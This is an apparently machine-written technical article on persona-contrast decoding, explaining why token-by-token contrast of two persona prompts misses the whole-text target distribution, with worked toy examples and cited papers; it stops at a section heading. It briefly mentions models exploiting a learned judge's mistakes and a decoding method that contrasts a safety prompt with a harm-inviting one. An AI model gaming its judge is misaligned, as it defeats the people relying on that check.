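# Token-by-token persona contrast versus conditioning a whole text on a persona

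## Persona prompts, next-token probabilities and the contrast rule

Persona contrast steers a language model while it generates text, without retraining. The operator writes two instructions, one describing the character the model should express and one describing the character it should avoid. At every word, the model runs once under each instruction, and the method favours words that are more probable under the first than under the second. The same comparison can be made for a finished text by calculating how many times more probable the whole text is under the first instruction. This text-level ratio is exactly the product of the word-level ratios. However, texts generated word by word in this way do not generally follow the distribution over whole texts that the text-level ratio defines.

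### Tokens, the chain rule and two ways to choose

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or a special marker that ends the text. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities form the next-token distribution.

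The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule. For a text $y$ of $T$ tokens, written after a prompt $c$,

$$p(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The rule is exact, and it assumes nothing about tokens being independent, since each factor already takes account of everything before it.

To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Sampling picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs give different texts, each with a frequency that matches its probability. Greedy choice always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Dividing the logits by a setting called temperature sharpens the distribution when the temperature is below 1, and temperature 0 means greedy choice. Greedy choice can miss the most probable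 text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, and another has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Greedy choice takes the first token and ends with a text of probability 0.06, though the second token leads to a text of probability 0.4.

### How a prompt sets a persona

A system prompt is a block of instructions that a developer places before the conversation. By convention, these instructions apply throughout and override any later message that conflicts with them (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Developers use them to set content rules, output formats and personas. Models learn this precedence in training but often fail to follow it. When Mu and colleagues put between one and twenty if-then rules into the system prompt of a text-adventure game, pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules increased, even without a hostile user.

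Persona prompts also have to work against the model's default character, the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first round of training on text, and that later training draws out and refines this one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model that is playing a six-year-old and, when asked for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius.

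A persona is different from the prompt that requests it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes them formally by treating the persona as a pattern of behaviour and assigning it a set of prompts that describe and ask for it. The formulas below contain only prompts, so if a prompt describes the character badly, they will measure fit to that bad description.

### Token ratios multiply to the sequence ratio

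Call the wanted prompt $c_+$ and the unwanted prompt $c_-$, and write $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the same model's probabilities under each. The token ratio compares the two on one token, given the same preceding text, and the sequence ratio compares them on the complete text:

$$r_t = \frac{p_+(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p_-(y_t \mid y_{<t})}, \qquad R(y) = \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t .$$

The last equality comes from applying the chain rule to both the numerator and the denominator. We can use the iron question again as an example, with a six-year-old as the wanted persona, the default assistant as the unwanted one, and "Very hot" as the answer. The answer is three tokens long, counting the end marker. The probabilities in this example are invented.

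| Token | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | $r_t$ | $\ln r_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.79 |
| hot | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| end marker | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 1.61 |
| whole text | 0.06 | 0.0025 | 24 | 3.18 |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives 0.06 and 0.0025, a ratio of 24. Multiplying the token ratios, 6 × 0.8 × 5, also gives 24.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log R = \sum_t \log r_t$, so each token adds evidence about which prompt was used. "Very" is evidence for the child prompt. "Hot" is slight evidence against it, because an assistant that had somehow begun with "Very" would be even more likely than the child to say "hot" next. Stopping there is strong evidence for the child prompt, since an assistant would go on to give a figure. Someone who started with even odds between the two prompts should end at 24 to 1 in favor of the child prompt.

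### The per-token rule

The contrast rule turns these ratios into a way of writing. It starts from a base distribution $p_0$ and a strength $\lambda$. At each step it multiplies every candidate's base probability by that candidate's token ratio raised to the power $\lambda$, and rescales:

$$q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; r_t^{\lambda}}{Z_t} .$$

Here $Z_t$, the step normaliser, makes the new probabilities add up to one. The program then picks a token from $q$, appends it to the text under both prompts, and repeats.

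Implementations usually work on logits. A token's log-probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary, and adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The rule is therefore the same as $\text{softmax}(z_0 + \lambda(z_+ - z_-))$, with $z$ for the logits under each condition. The base may be the model with no persona prompt, or under either of the two prompts. Dong and colleagues take the wanted prompt as the base, so that $p_0 = p_+$ and

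$$q = \text{softmax}\big(z_+ + \lambda(z_+ - z_-)\big) \;\propto\; p_+^{\,1+\lambda}\; p_-^{-\lambda} .$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the contrast rule is ordinary prompting. Raising $\lambda$ moves the logits past $z_+$, directly away from $z_-$. The method roughly doubles the computation and needs access to logits, which is why Dong and colleagues tested open-weight models.

This example works through one full step, for the first word of the reply about iron. The vocabulary has four words, the base is $p_+$, and $\lambda = 1$.

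| Word | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | $r_t$ | $p_+ \times r_t$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Iron | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| It | 0.27 | 0.345 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 0.03 | 0.005 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The products sum to 2.46, which is $Z_t$ for this step. Greedy choice gives "Iron" under the wanted prompt alone, even though that prompt has made "Very" six times more likely. After the contrast, greedy choice gives "Very", and sampling gives it about 73% of the time.

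Real models show the same near miss. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-chat the false statement that the official language of France is English, told it to answer from the context, and asked for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country. The logit for "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1, but the logit for "French" fell only to 17.6, so greedy decoding still produced "French". If the logits from before the prompt change served as $z_-$ at the same position, any $\lambda$ above about 0.08 would put "English" first.

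A word gains probability only if its ratio, raised to the power $\lambda$, exceeds $Z_t$. In the iron table, a word with a ratio of 2 would therefore lose probability at this step, even though it is twice as probable under the wanted prompt as under the unwanted one. *EMO* (2026), which contrasts a model's predictions under successive versions of a context, notes that a token likewise gains under its correction only if its log-ratio is above average. "Very" and "Lava" have the same ratio, but their final probabilities differ by a factor of ten because the rule also weights each word by its base probability. They would tie if words were ranked by ratio alone.

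### Where the rule came from

Most of the parts date from 2020 to 2023, and researchers first tried them on models that are now small and old. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a small model to write under labels such as "positive" and "negative". As a larger model wrote, they used Bayes' rule at each step to compute the probability that the text so far, plus each candidate token, belonged to the wanted class. With equal priors, and ignoring their adjustment for length, that probability is $R/(1+R)$ for the partial text. It levels off near one once the evidence is strong, whereas the ratio $R$ itself keeps growing.

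*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the per-token rule in the form above, with three separate models: a base, an "expert" trained on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. Its tests show that the choice of base and contrast matters. For 52% of prompts, at least one of plain GPT-2's 25 continuations was toxic. The full method at strength 2 cut that to 13%. A variant with no expert reused the base model in that role, which gives it the same form as Dong and colleagues' rule. It reached 19%, but its text was much less fluent, with a perplexity of 52 against 32 for the full method and 25 for plain GPT-2. Perplexity is higher when another model assigns the text a lower probability.

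The name "contrastive decoding" comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, who contrasted a large model with a small one to suppress the small one's faults, such as repetition. When they ranked tokens by ratio alone, the nonsense token "NetMessage" scored highest in one context. Its probability was only 3 in a billion under the large model, but it was far lower under the small one. They therefore added a cutoff that discards any token less than a tenth as probable as the large model's most probable token, and later methods often use it too. In the iron example the cutoff would be 0.04 and would remove "Lava", even though a six-year-old might well say it. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, showed that the subtraction can also demote an obvious answer because the small model also gives it a high probability.

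The idea of contrasting two prompts instead of two models came from image generation, where classifier-free guidance strengthens a caption's influence by contrasting a model's predictions with and without it. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to text. One experiment contrasted an edited system prompt, such as one asking for a sad response, with the model's default prompt. At the best guidance weight, 3, human judges preferred the guided output for following the system prompt 75% of the time. This weight is measured from the unwanted prompt, so 3 corresponds to $\lambda = 2$ when the base is $p_+$.

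*ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a safety prompt with a reversed version that invites harm, using $\text{softmax}(z_+ - \alpha z_-)$. Dividing $(1+\lambda)z_+ - \lambda z_-$ by $1+\lambda$ gives $z_+ - \alpha z_-$ with $\alpha = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Dividing all logits by a positive number doesn't change which is largest, so under greedy choice $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ pick the same tokens. Under sampling, their token probabilities differ because the division acts as a change in temperature.

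The system-prompt contrast that Dong and colleagues present in 2026 thus applies a rule already several years old to personas. It remains mostly a research technique, and *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that few language-model systems use this kind of guidance when generating text.

Much of the testing involved no sampling. Krause and colleagues chose tokens greedily, and Zhong and colleagues' published pseudocode does the same. Dong and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0. Li and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a few high-scoring drafts and extends them. These experiments can show whether a steered answer is good, but they reveal little about how often different answers would appear under sampling.

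The formulas seem to promise that sampling token by token will produce whole texts in the right proportions. Li and colleagues began with a whole-text objective, the logarithm of the sequence ratio between their two models, called it intractable to optimise, and split it into token scores. Sanchez and colleagues multiplied their guided next-token distributions together and stated that the product is proportional to the corresponding expression for the whole text. Work on images gives some reason to doubt the promise. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reports that guided image models do not faithfully sample the distribution that guidance appears to target, and that two standard samplers yield different distributions. But those models refine a whole picture from noise, whereas a text is a chain of tokens whose ratios multiply to exactly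 the ratio for the whole text. If every token ratio is correct, how can the texts come out in the wrong proportions?

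## What it can mean to condition a whole text on a persona

Whether texts appear in the right proportions depends on the target distribution, and "text written in the wanted persona" can refer to at least four distributions. The first is the prompted distribution, $p_+(y)$, the model's own distribution over whole texts under the wanted prompt. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 draws from it exactly. Marks and colleagues describe prompting as conditioning in this strict sense.

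The other three start from a base distribution and reweight it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write such targets in a common form, $p_0(y)\,\phi(y)$ rescaled to sum to one, where $\phi$ is a score for the complete text. The score can be

- the sequence ratio raised to the strength, $R(y)^\lambda$, which gives the whole-text target;
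- the probability that the wanted prompt, and not the unwanted one, produced the text, which gives what we can call the posterior target;
- one if a judge who has read the whole text says that it shows the trait and zero if not, which gives the judged target. The judge can be a person or another model.

Suppose a model asked for the melting point of iron can give only four complete answers. The wanted prompt again asks the model to answer as a six-year-old, and the unwanted prompt is the default assistant's. All three reweighted targets use $p_+$ as their base, with $\lambda = 1$ and equal prior odds for the two prompts. The judge accepts an answer if a six-year-old could plausibly have given it. The probabilities under the two prompts are made up, and the other probabilities are calculated from them.

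| Answer | $p_-$ | $p_+$ (prompted) | $R$ | Whole-text target | Posterior target | Judged target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It melts at 1,538 °C." | 96% | 64% | 0.67 | 2.6% | 43.1% | 0 |
| "I'm six! It melts at 1,538 °C." | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 61.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
| "Very hot." | 1% | 24% | 24 | 35.6% | 38.8% | 92.3% |
| "I don't know." | 2.9% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 7.7% |

The whole-text target almost eliminates the plain adult answer, but it gives most of the probability to an answer in which a child states her age and then gives the adult answer, which the judge rejects. "I don't know" passes the judge but loses probability in the whole-text target because the assistant says it slightly more often than the child does.

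### The whole-text target as a trade-off

Why multiply the base by a power of $R$, and not by some other function of it? One justification comes from reinforcement learning, where developers train a model to earn a high reward and penalise it for drifting away from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution $q$ and a base $p_0$,

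$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)} .$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$ measures how many times more probable a text is under $q$ than under $p_0$, averaging the logarithm of that ratio over texts drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Now let the reward for a text be $\log R(y)$, the total evidence for the wanted prompt, and let $1/\lambda$ be the price of drift. We look for the $q$ that maximises

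$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log R(y)] - \frac{1}{\lambda} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0) = -\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)\,R(y)^{\lambda}} .$$

The right-hand side looks like another KL divergence, except that $p_0 R^\lambda$ does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y p_0(y) R(y)^\lambda$, gives the whole-text target, which we can write $\pi_\lambda$. The objective becomes

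$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z - \frac{1}{\lambda} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) .$$

Only the second term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = \pi_\lambda$. The whole-text target is therefore the unique optimum if $Z$ is finite, but for some pairs of prompts $Z$ is infinite.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived this result for rewards in general, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short, similar proof. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, applied it with $\log R$ as the reward. One of their two prompts introduces an answer as an example of excellent reasoning, and the other introduces it as an example of wrong reasoning. Their base is the model with neither introduction.

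The derivation also shows why the base is needed. Without the penalty, the best $q$ puts all its probability on the text with the highest ratio, a result Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. In the iron example, the model would give the "I'm six!" answer every time.

### The probability that the persona wrote the text

The posterior target comes from a different question. Suppose someone picks the wanted prompt with probability $w$ and the unwanted one with probability $1-w$, generates a text, and shows us only the text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the wanted prompt is

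$$P(c_+ \mid y) = \frac{w\,p_+(y)}{w\,p_+(y) + (1-w)\,p_-(y)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{w}{1-w} + \log R(y)\right),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from zero to one. With even odds the first logarithm is zero, and a ratio of 24 gives a posterior of 0.96. A reader can also update this probability after every word, which is the starting point for methods that choose words with a listener in mind.

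Krause and colleagues compute this probability for partial texts, after dividing the log-probabilities by the number of tokens so far and multiplying by a learned scale. If that scale is 1, the three tokens of "Very hot" yield 0.74 instead of 0.96. They found that this adjustment made generation more robust when texts vary in length. However, the result is no longer the Bayesian probability, because evidence stops accumulating as the text grows.

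For one particular base, the posterior target turns out to be nothing new. Let $p_0$ be the mixture of the two personas, $w\,p_+ + (1-w)\,p_-$. This is the same expression as the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel:

$$p_0(y)\,P(c_+ \mid y) = w\,p_+(y) .$$

Rescaling removes the constant $w$ and leaves exactly $p_+$. In the iron example, an even mixture gives "Very hot" a probability of 0.125. Multiplying this by 0.96 gives 0.12, half of the 0.24 it has under the wanted prompt. Every other answer also gets half its probability under that prompt. Conditioning a mixture of child and assistant on the child therefore only requires using the child prompt and sampling normally.

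Two papers treat a real model as such a mixture. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) writes the model's distribution as a weighted sum over many personas. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) splits the unprompted model's distribution into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part and proves that prompts can shift the weight between them. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers trained on sequences that are each generated from a hidden rule drawn at random. The best possible predictor for such data is exactly a mixture of the rules' next-token predictions, each weighted by the rule's posterior probability given the tokens so far. A trained transformer only approximates this predictor. The weights have to change as the text grows, because a fixed half-and-half mixture of a child and an assistant at every token would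 produce sentences that switch between the two.

Something similar seems to happen in language models. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures the surprisal, a measure of improbability, that a model assigns to text it wrote in a role. Under a prompt that does not mention the role, surprisal is very high for the opening tokens. Over the next several dozen tokens, average surprisal falls towards its level under the role's own prompt, as it would if the model were gradually inferring the role from the text. This is indirect evidence for a mixture, but it does not show that the mixture has only two parts.

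With a third part, the cancellation fails. If the unprompted model also gives some weight to a poet, the posterior target becomes

$$p_+(y) \times \frac{p_0(y)}{w\,p_+(y) + (1-w)\,p_-(y)},$$

up to a constant, which inflates texts that the poet likes. The two-way posterior asks only whether the child or the assistant is the likelier author, and a poem that neither would write can still look more like the child's.

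### When the evidence is already strong

The ratio and the posterior rank texts in the same order, but they reward extra evidence by different amounts. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two answers that people would prefer to a reference answer with probability 0.99 and 0.999. Relative to the base, the second answer gains a factor of 10 over the first if the reward is the raw log-odds, but only 1.01 if the reward is the log-probability. The same arithmetic applies to prompts. The whole-text target at $\lambda = 1$ gives the factor of 10, although a reader who is already 99% sure that a child is speaking would hardly notice the improvement. The posterior target gives the factor of 1.01.

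A mixture can also limit the ratio. If the model under the unwanted prompt gives the wanted persona a small weight $\varepsilon$, then $p_-$ is at least $\varepsilon\,p_+$, so $R$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$. This limit is loose when $\varepsilon$ is very small, since a weight of one in a million allows a ratio of up to a million.

The two targets are nearly the same when the evidence is weak. When the posterior is well below one, it is close to the prior odds times $R$, and the constant odds drop out on rescaling, which leaves the whole-text target with $\lambda = 1$. The targets diverge around the point where $R$ equals $(1-w)/w$, so the prior in effect sets how much evidence is enough. Wang and colleagues set that point with a reference answer, and for helpfulness they chose one better than 85% of the answers the model would ordinarily give.

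They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, once with raw rewards and once with saturating ones. The saturating version did better at every strength of KL penalty, and the raw version got worse as it moved far from its base. Part of the advantage came from how the two traits were combined. An answer that scores 0.9 on both traits has the same total log-odds as one that scores 0.45 and 0.99, so raw rewards score them equally. Multiplying the probabilities instead favours the balanced answer by 1.8 to 1. These rewards came from human preferences, not pairs of prompts, but the same imbalance could arise in a persona meant to be both young and polite. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the broader point that people usually don't want to maximise reward without limit when they condition a model.

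Tan and colleagues come close to both targets. They interpret the logistic function of $\log R$, up to a temperature, as the probability that an answer is better under the excellent-reasoning prompt. This probability saturates, but the target they derive does not, because it uses $\log R$ itself.

### Why the prompt alone may not be enough

The case for the whole-text target depends on the model's own portrayal of the persona, $p_+$, being too weak, because $p_+$ can already be sampled exactly without extra computation. If the base is $p_-$ and the strength is 1, the whole-text target is $p_+$. At higher strengths, the distribution overemphasises the condition, as Sanchez and colleagues say of their version of the formula. If the base is $p_+$, any positive strength has this effect. In both cases, the target favours text that shows more of the persona than is typical under $p_+$.

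Dong and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-14B to act as a student who is bad at maths, but it still solved 91% of a set of school word problems. Contrast at strength 1 reduced this to 31.5%, and at strength 2 to 11%. Olmo-3.1-32B fell to 19% from the prompt alone, so contrast had much less room to lower its score. The test counts lower scores as better, so it could not detect when the simulated student had become implausibly bad. Their reading-level test measures how far the writing is from a target school grade. When asked to write like people of various ages, Qwen-2.5-14B missed the target by an average of 3.4 grades with the prompt alone and 1.8 at strength 2.

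### A prompt is a proxy for a trait

The ratio compares prompts, not traits, so a text can have a high ratio without showing much of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists pairs of prompts that stand in for traits. One of its prompts for a humorous assistant asks for "jokes, puns, and playful language", and the opposite prompt asks for straightforward, serious answers. A string of bad puns would get a high ratio, while a deadpan story that makes every reader laugh might get only a modest one.

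Sometimes the prompt fails even to push in the right direction. Choi and Li asked Llama-2-7B-chat whether it would say various statements associated with 99 personas, and counted how often its yes or no matched the persona:

| What the prompt contained | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| No mention of the persona | 65.5% |
| An instruction to assume the named persona | 53.9% |
| A one-sentence description of the persona | 74.9% |
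| Three example statements chosen by likelihood ratio | 88.1% |

The trait was the same in every row, but naming it made the model a worse match than saying nothing, so a contrast built on that name could have amplified the wrong behaviour. Wording matters even for plain formatting instructions. Dong and colleagues wrote one set of instructions in five equivalent ways, and strict compliance under the prompt alone ranged from 57% to 64%. They also found that amplifying a prompt for a student who is good at maths lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy from 92.5% to 75.5% at strength 2. Past a certain strength, amplifying the difference in the model's probabilities between that prompt and its opposite did not amplify skill at maths.

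*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) measures both the log-ratio and the score from a separate reward model, although it contrasts a model before and after preference training, not two prompts. As the weight on the contrast increased, the average log-ratio of the generated answers kept rising, while the reward score rose steeply and then levelled off about halfway. The two scores correlated strongly across individual answers, so the log-ratio was a good proxy for the reward score until the reward score levelled off.

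The judged target uses a judge of the trait itself instead of the prompts. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. Its target assigns zero probability to every text that contains a curse and leaves all other texts in their original proportions. One can sample from a judged target by generating texts from the base until the judge accepts one. In the iron example, the judge accepts 26% of what the wanted prompt produces, so each answer takes about four attempts. For rare traits, an answer can take thousands. The judge may also be wrong, and Korbak and colleagues warn that models trained against a learned judge can find and exploit its mistakes.

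### Which distributions the per-token rule misses

Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to sample from it. A method can fail at either one. If the whole-text target gives high probability to bad puns, even a perfect sampler will produce them, and more lookahead won't help.

Whether token-by-token generation leaves a gap therefore depends on the target distribution. If the target is the prompted distribution $p_+$, there is no gap, because ordinary sampling is exact. The per-token rule also reproduces $p_+$ when its base is $p_-$ and its strength is 1. Each product is then $p_- \cdot (p_+/p_-) = p_+$, so the products already sum to one and the normaliser at each step has no effect.

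Token-by-token sampling can also match the posterior target exactly. If the base is the two-persona mixture, multiplying each next-token probability by the posterior for the text up to and including that token, then rescaling, gives the next-token probabilities of $p_+$. Krause and colleagues' rule has this form, but they used a separate, larger model as the base and raised the posterior to a power above one, so an exact match is not guaranteed in their experiments.

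For the judged target, the exact rule requires the probability that the *finished* text will pass, given only its beginning. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) train a predictor to estimate this probability. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier is unsuitable because it scores only the text written so far.

The remaining target is the whole-text target, which is the standard of comparison from here on unless stated otherwise. Its formula has the same base probabilities, ratios and exponent as the per-token rule. But Tan and colleagues prove that sampling from it one token at a time requires an additional factor at every token except the last.

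## Why correct token ratios still produce the wrong distribution over texts

The missing factor comes from $Z_t$, the normaliser that the per-token rule applies at each step. A toy example with four possible texts shows the error. Suppose the wanted prompt describes someone who loves dogs, the unwanted prompt describes someone who loves cats, and a user asks about their weekend. Every reply has two tokens. Token A opens a reply about pets, and token B opens a reply about the weather. Both personas open with A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. After A, the dog lover continues with X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time, and the cat lover does the reverse. After B, both choose X or Y with equal probability. The base is $p_+$ and $\lambda = 1$.

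| Text | $p_+$ | $R$ | $p_+ \times R$ | Whole-text target | Per-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A X | 0.36 | 9 | 3.24 | 84.28% | 39.95% |
| A Y | 0.04 | 1/9 | 0.004 | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| B X | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 7.80% | 30% |
| B Y | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 7.80% | 30% |

Texts open with A 84.4% of the time under the target but only 40% under the rule, even though every token ratio in the calculation is exact.

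At the first step the personas agree, so both token ratios are 1 and the probabilities of A and B stay at 0.4 and 0.6. After A, the rule multiplies 0.9 by 9 to get 8.1, and 0.1 by 1/9 to get 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 8.11, gives X a probability of 99.9%. The ninefold ratio raises X relative to Y, but it cannot raise A relative to B because the program has already picked one of them. Compared with ordinary prompting, the contrast raises the probability of "A X" only from 36% to 40%.

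### Step normalisers do not cancel

For any text, we can multiply the rule's next-token probabilities together and collect the terms:

$$q(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, r_t^{\lambda}}{Z_t} = \frac{p_0(y)\, R(y)^{\lambda}}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t} .$$

The numerator is exactly what the whole-text target asks for. The target divides it by a single number $Z$, its sum over all texts. Dividing one distribution by the other gives

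$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y)}{q(y)} = \frac{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t}{Z} .$$

$Z$ is the same for every text, so it does not affect their proportions, but the product of the step normalisers does. Each $Z_t$ depends on the tokens before it, so two texts with different first tokens can have different normalisers from then on. In the example, $Z_1 = 1$ for every text, while $Z_2$ is 8.11 after A and 1 after B. Sanchez and colleagues state that the guided next-token distributions multiply to something proportional to the whole-text expression, but they leave out this product.

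*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) proves the same identity for a related rule and also shows that $Z$ equals the product of normalisers averaged over texts that the rule generates. Here that average is 0.4 × 8.11 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.84. The per-token rule therefore undersamples every text whose product is above this average and oversamples every text whose product is below it. "A X" should appear 8.11/3.84 = 2.1 times as often as it does, and the two weather replies should appear about a quarter as often as they do.

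The problem is older than language-model steering. Researchers who study sequence models distinguish locally normalised models, which rescale scores at every step, from globally normalised ones, which rescale them once over all complete outputs. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) notes that the local normaliser is easy to compute, which helped make locally normalised models the standard choice for training.

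This problem also affects software that makes a model write in a fixed format. Programs that need valid JSON, a common data format, usually block any token that would immediately break the format and rescale the probabilities of the rest. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as widely deployed in commercial systems and explains that it distorts the model's distribution. In the formula above, the method sets $r_t$ to 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one, so $Z_t$ is the share of probability on allowed tokens. A path on which the model repeatedly gave high probability to invalid tokens has a small product of normalisers, so the rule generates it too often.

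Errors also build up over a text. Suppose a long reply consists of ten passages, each an independent copy of the A/B example. The chance that at least eight of them are about pets is 80% under the target and 1.2% under the per-token rule. Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a similar chain of repeated passages and show that the KL divergence from the target to their per-token rule grows in proportion to length.

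### The normaliser measures how much the personas differ

When the base is $p_+$, the step normaliser has a simple interpretation. Writing out the sum over the vocabulary gives

$$Z_t = \sum_{v} p_+(v) \left( \frac{p_+(v)}{p_-(v)} \right)^{\lambda} = \sum_{v} p_+(v)^{1+\lambda}\, p_-(v)^{-\lambda},$$

where all the probabilities are for the next token $v$ given the same preceding text. The Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another, contains the same sum. For an order $\alpha$ other than 1,

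$$D_\alpha(p_+ \,\|\, p_-) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_v p_+(v)^{\alpha}\, p_-(v)^{1-\alpha} .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1 + \lambda$ and solving for the sum gives

$$Z_t = \exp\!\big(\lambda\, D_{1+\lambda}(p_+ \,\|\, p_-)\big).$$

The divergence is zero if the two prompts give the same next-token distribution and positive otherwise, so $Z_t$ is 1 where the personas agree and larger where they differ. After A the divergence is $\log 8.11 = 2.09$, and after B it is zero. The sum of the divergences along a text is the logarithm of its product of normalisers, divided by $\lambda$. The rule therefore undersamples texts that pass through places where the personas differ most, even though the method is meant to bring out their differences.

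The order of the divergence determines which differences between the personas count most. At low strength, the order is near 1 and the divergence is close to the KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over the tokens that the wanted persona would write. At high orders, it approaches the logarithm of the largest token ratio in the vocabulary, however rare that token is. Suppose $p_+$ gives some nonsense token a probability of one in a million and $p_-$ gives it one in a trillion. At $\lambda = 1$, this token alone adds 1 to the normaliser, as much as the whole vocabulary contributes when the personas agree. The cutoff that Li and colleagues introduced would discard the token before the sum, so it also keeps such tokens from inflating $Z_t$.

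The direction of the error depends on the base and the strength. If the base is $p_-$, the same algebra gives $Z_t = \exp((\lambda - 1) D_\lambda(p_+ \| p_-))$, and the exponent changes sign at $\lambda = 1$. The table shows the results for the A/B example. The per-token rule opens with A 40% of the time in every row because both first-token ratios are 1, and raising them to any power leaves them at 1.

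| Strength, base $p_-$ | Strength for the same target, base $p_+$ | $Z_2$ after A | Target opens with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.60 | 28.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.73 | 64.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 8.11 | 84.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 72.9 | 98.0% |

Increasing the strength therefore cannot make up for the missing factor, because it raises the target's share of A towards 100% but leaves the rule's share unchanged.

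With base $p_-$ and a strength between 0 and 1, the target is a weighted geometric average of the two personas, and disagreement between them makes the normaliser smaller than 1. Kurennoy and colleagues study such averages as a way to combine models trained for different goals, such as accuracy and brevity, without training a new one. In their example, two equally weighted models both open with one token with probability 3/8 and another with probability 5/8. They agree on what follows the 3/8 token, but after the 5/8 token each gives probability 0.9 to a different continuation. The whole-text average gives each opening probability 1/2, while the per-token rule leaves the 5/8 token at 5/8. Averaging token by token therefore produces too many texts on which the models disagree, while contrast with base $p_+$ produces too few.

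With a base that is neither persona, such as the model with no persona prompt, the normaliser is no longer a Rényi divergence and can fall on either side of 1. It is the average of $r_t^\lambda$ over the tokens that the base would write, and Jensen's inequality puts a floor under that average:

$$Z_t \;\geq\; \exp\!\Big(\lambda \big[ D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_-) - D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_+) \big]\Big).$$

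If the base is at least as close to the wanted persona as to the unwanted one, $Z_t$ is therefore at least 1. Tan and colleagues use such a base and analyse the case where the two distances are equal. If the base is much closer to the unwanted persona, $Z_t$ can fall below 1. Suppose the base in the A/B example followed A with X only 5% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$, $Z_2$ after A would be 0.56, and the per-token rule would produce text about pets too often.

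### The exact next-token probabilities

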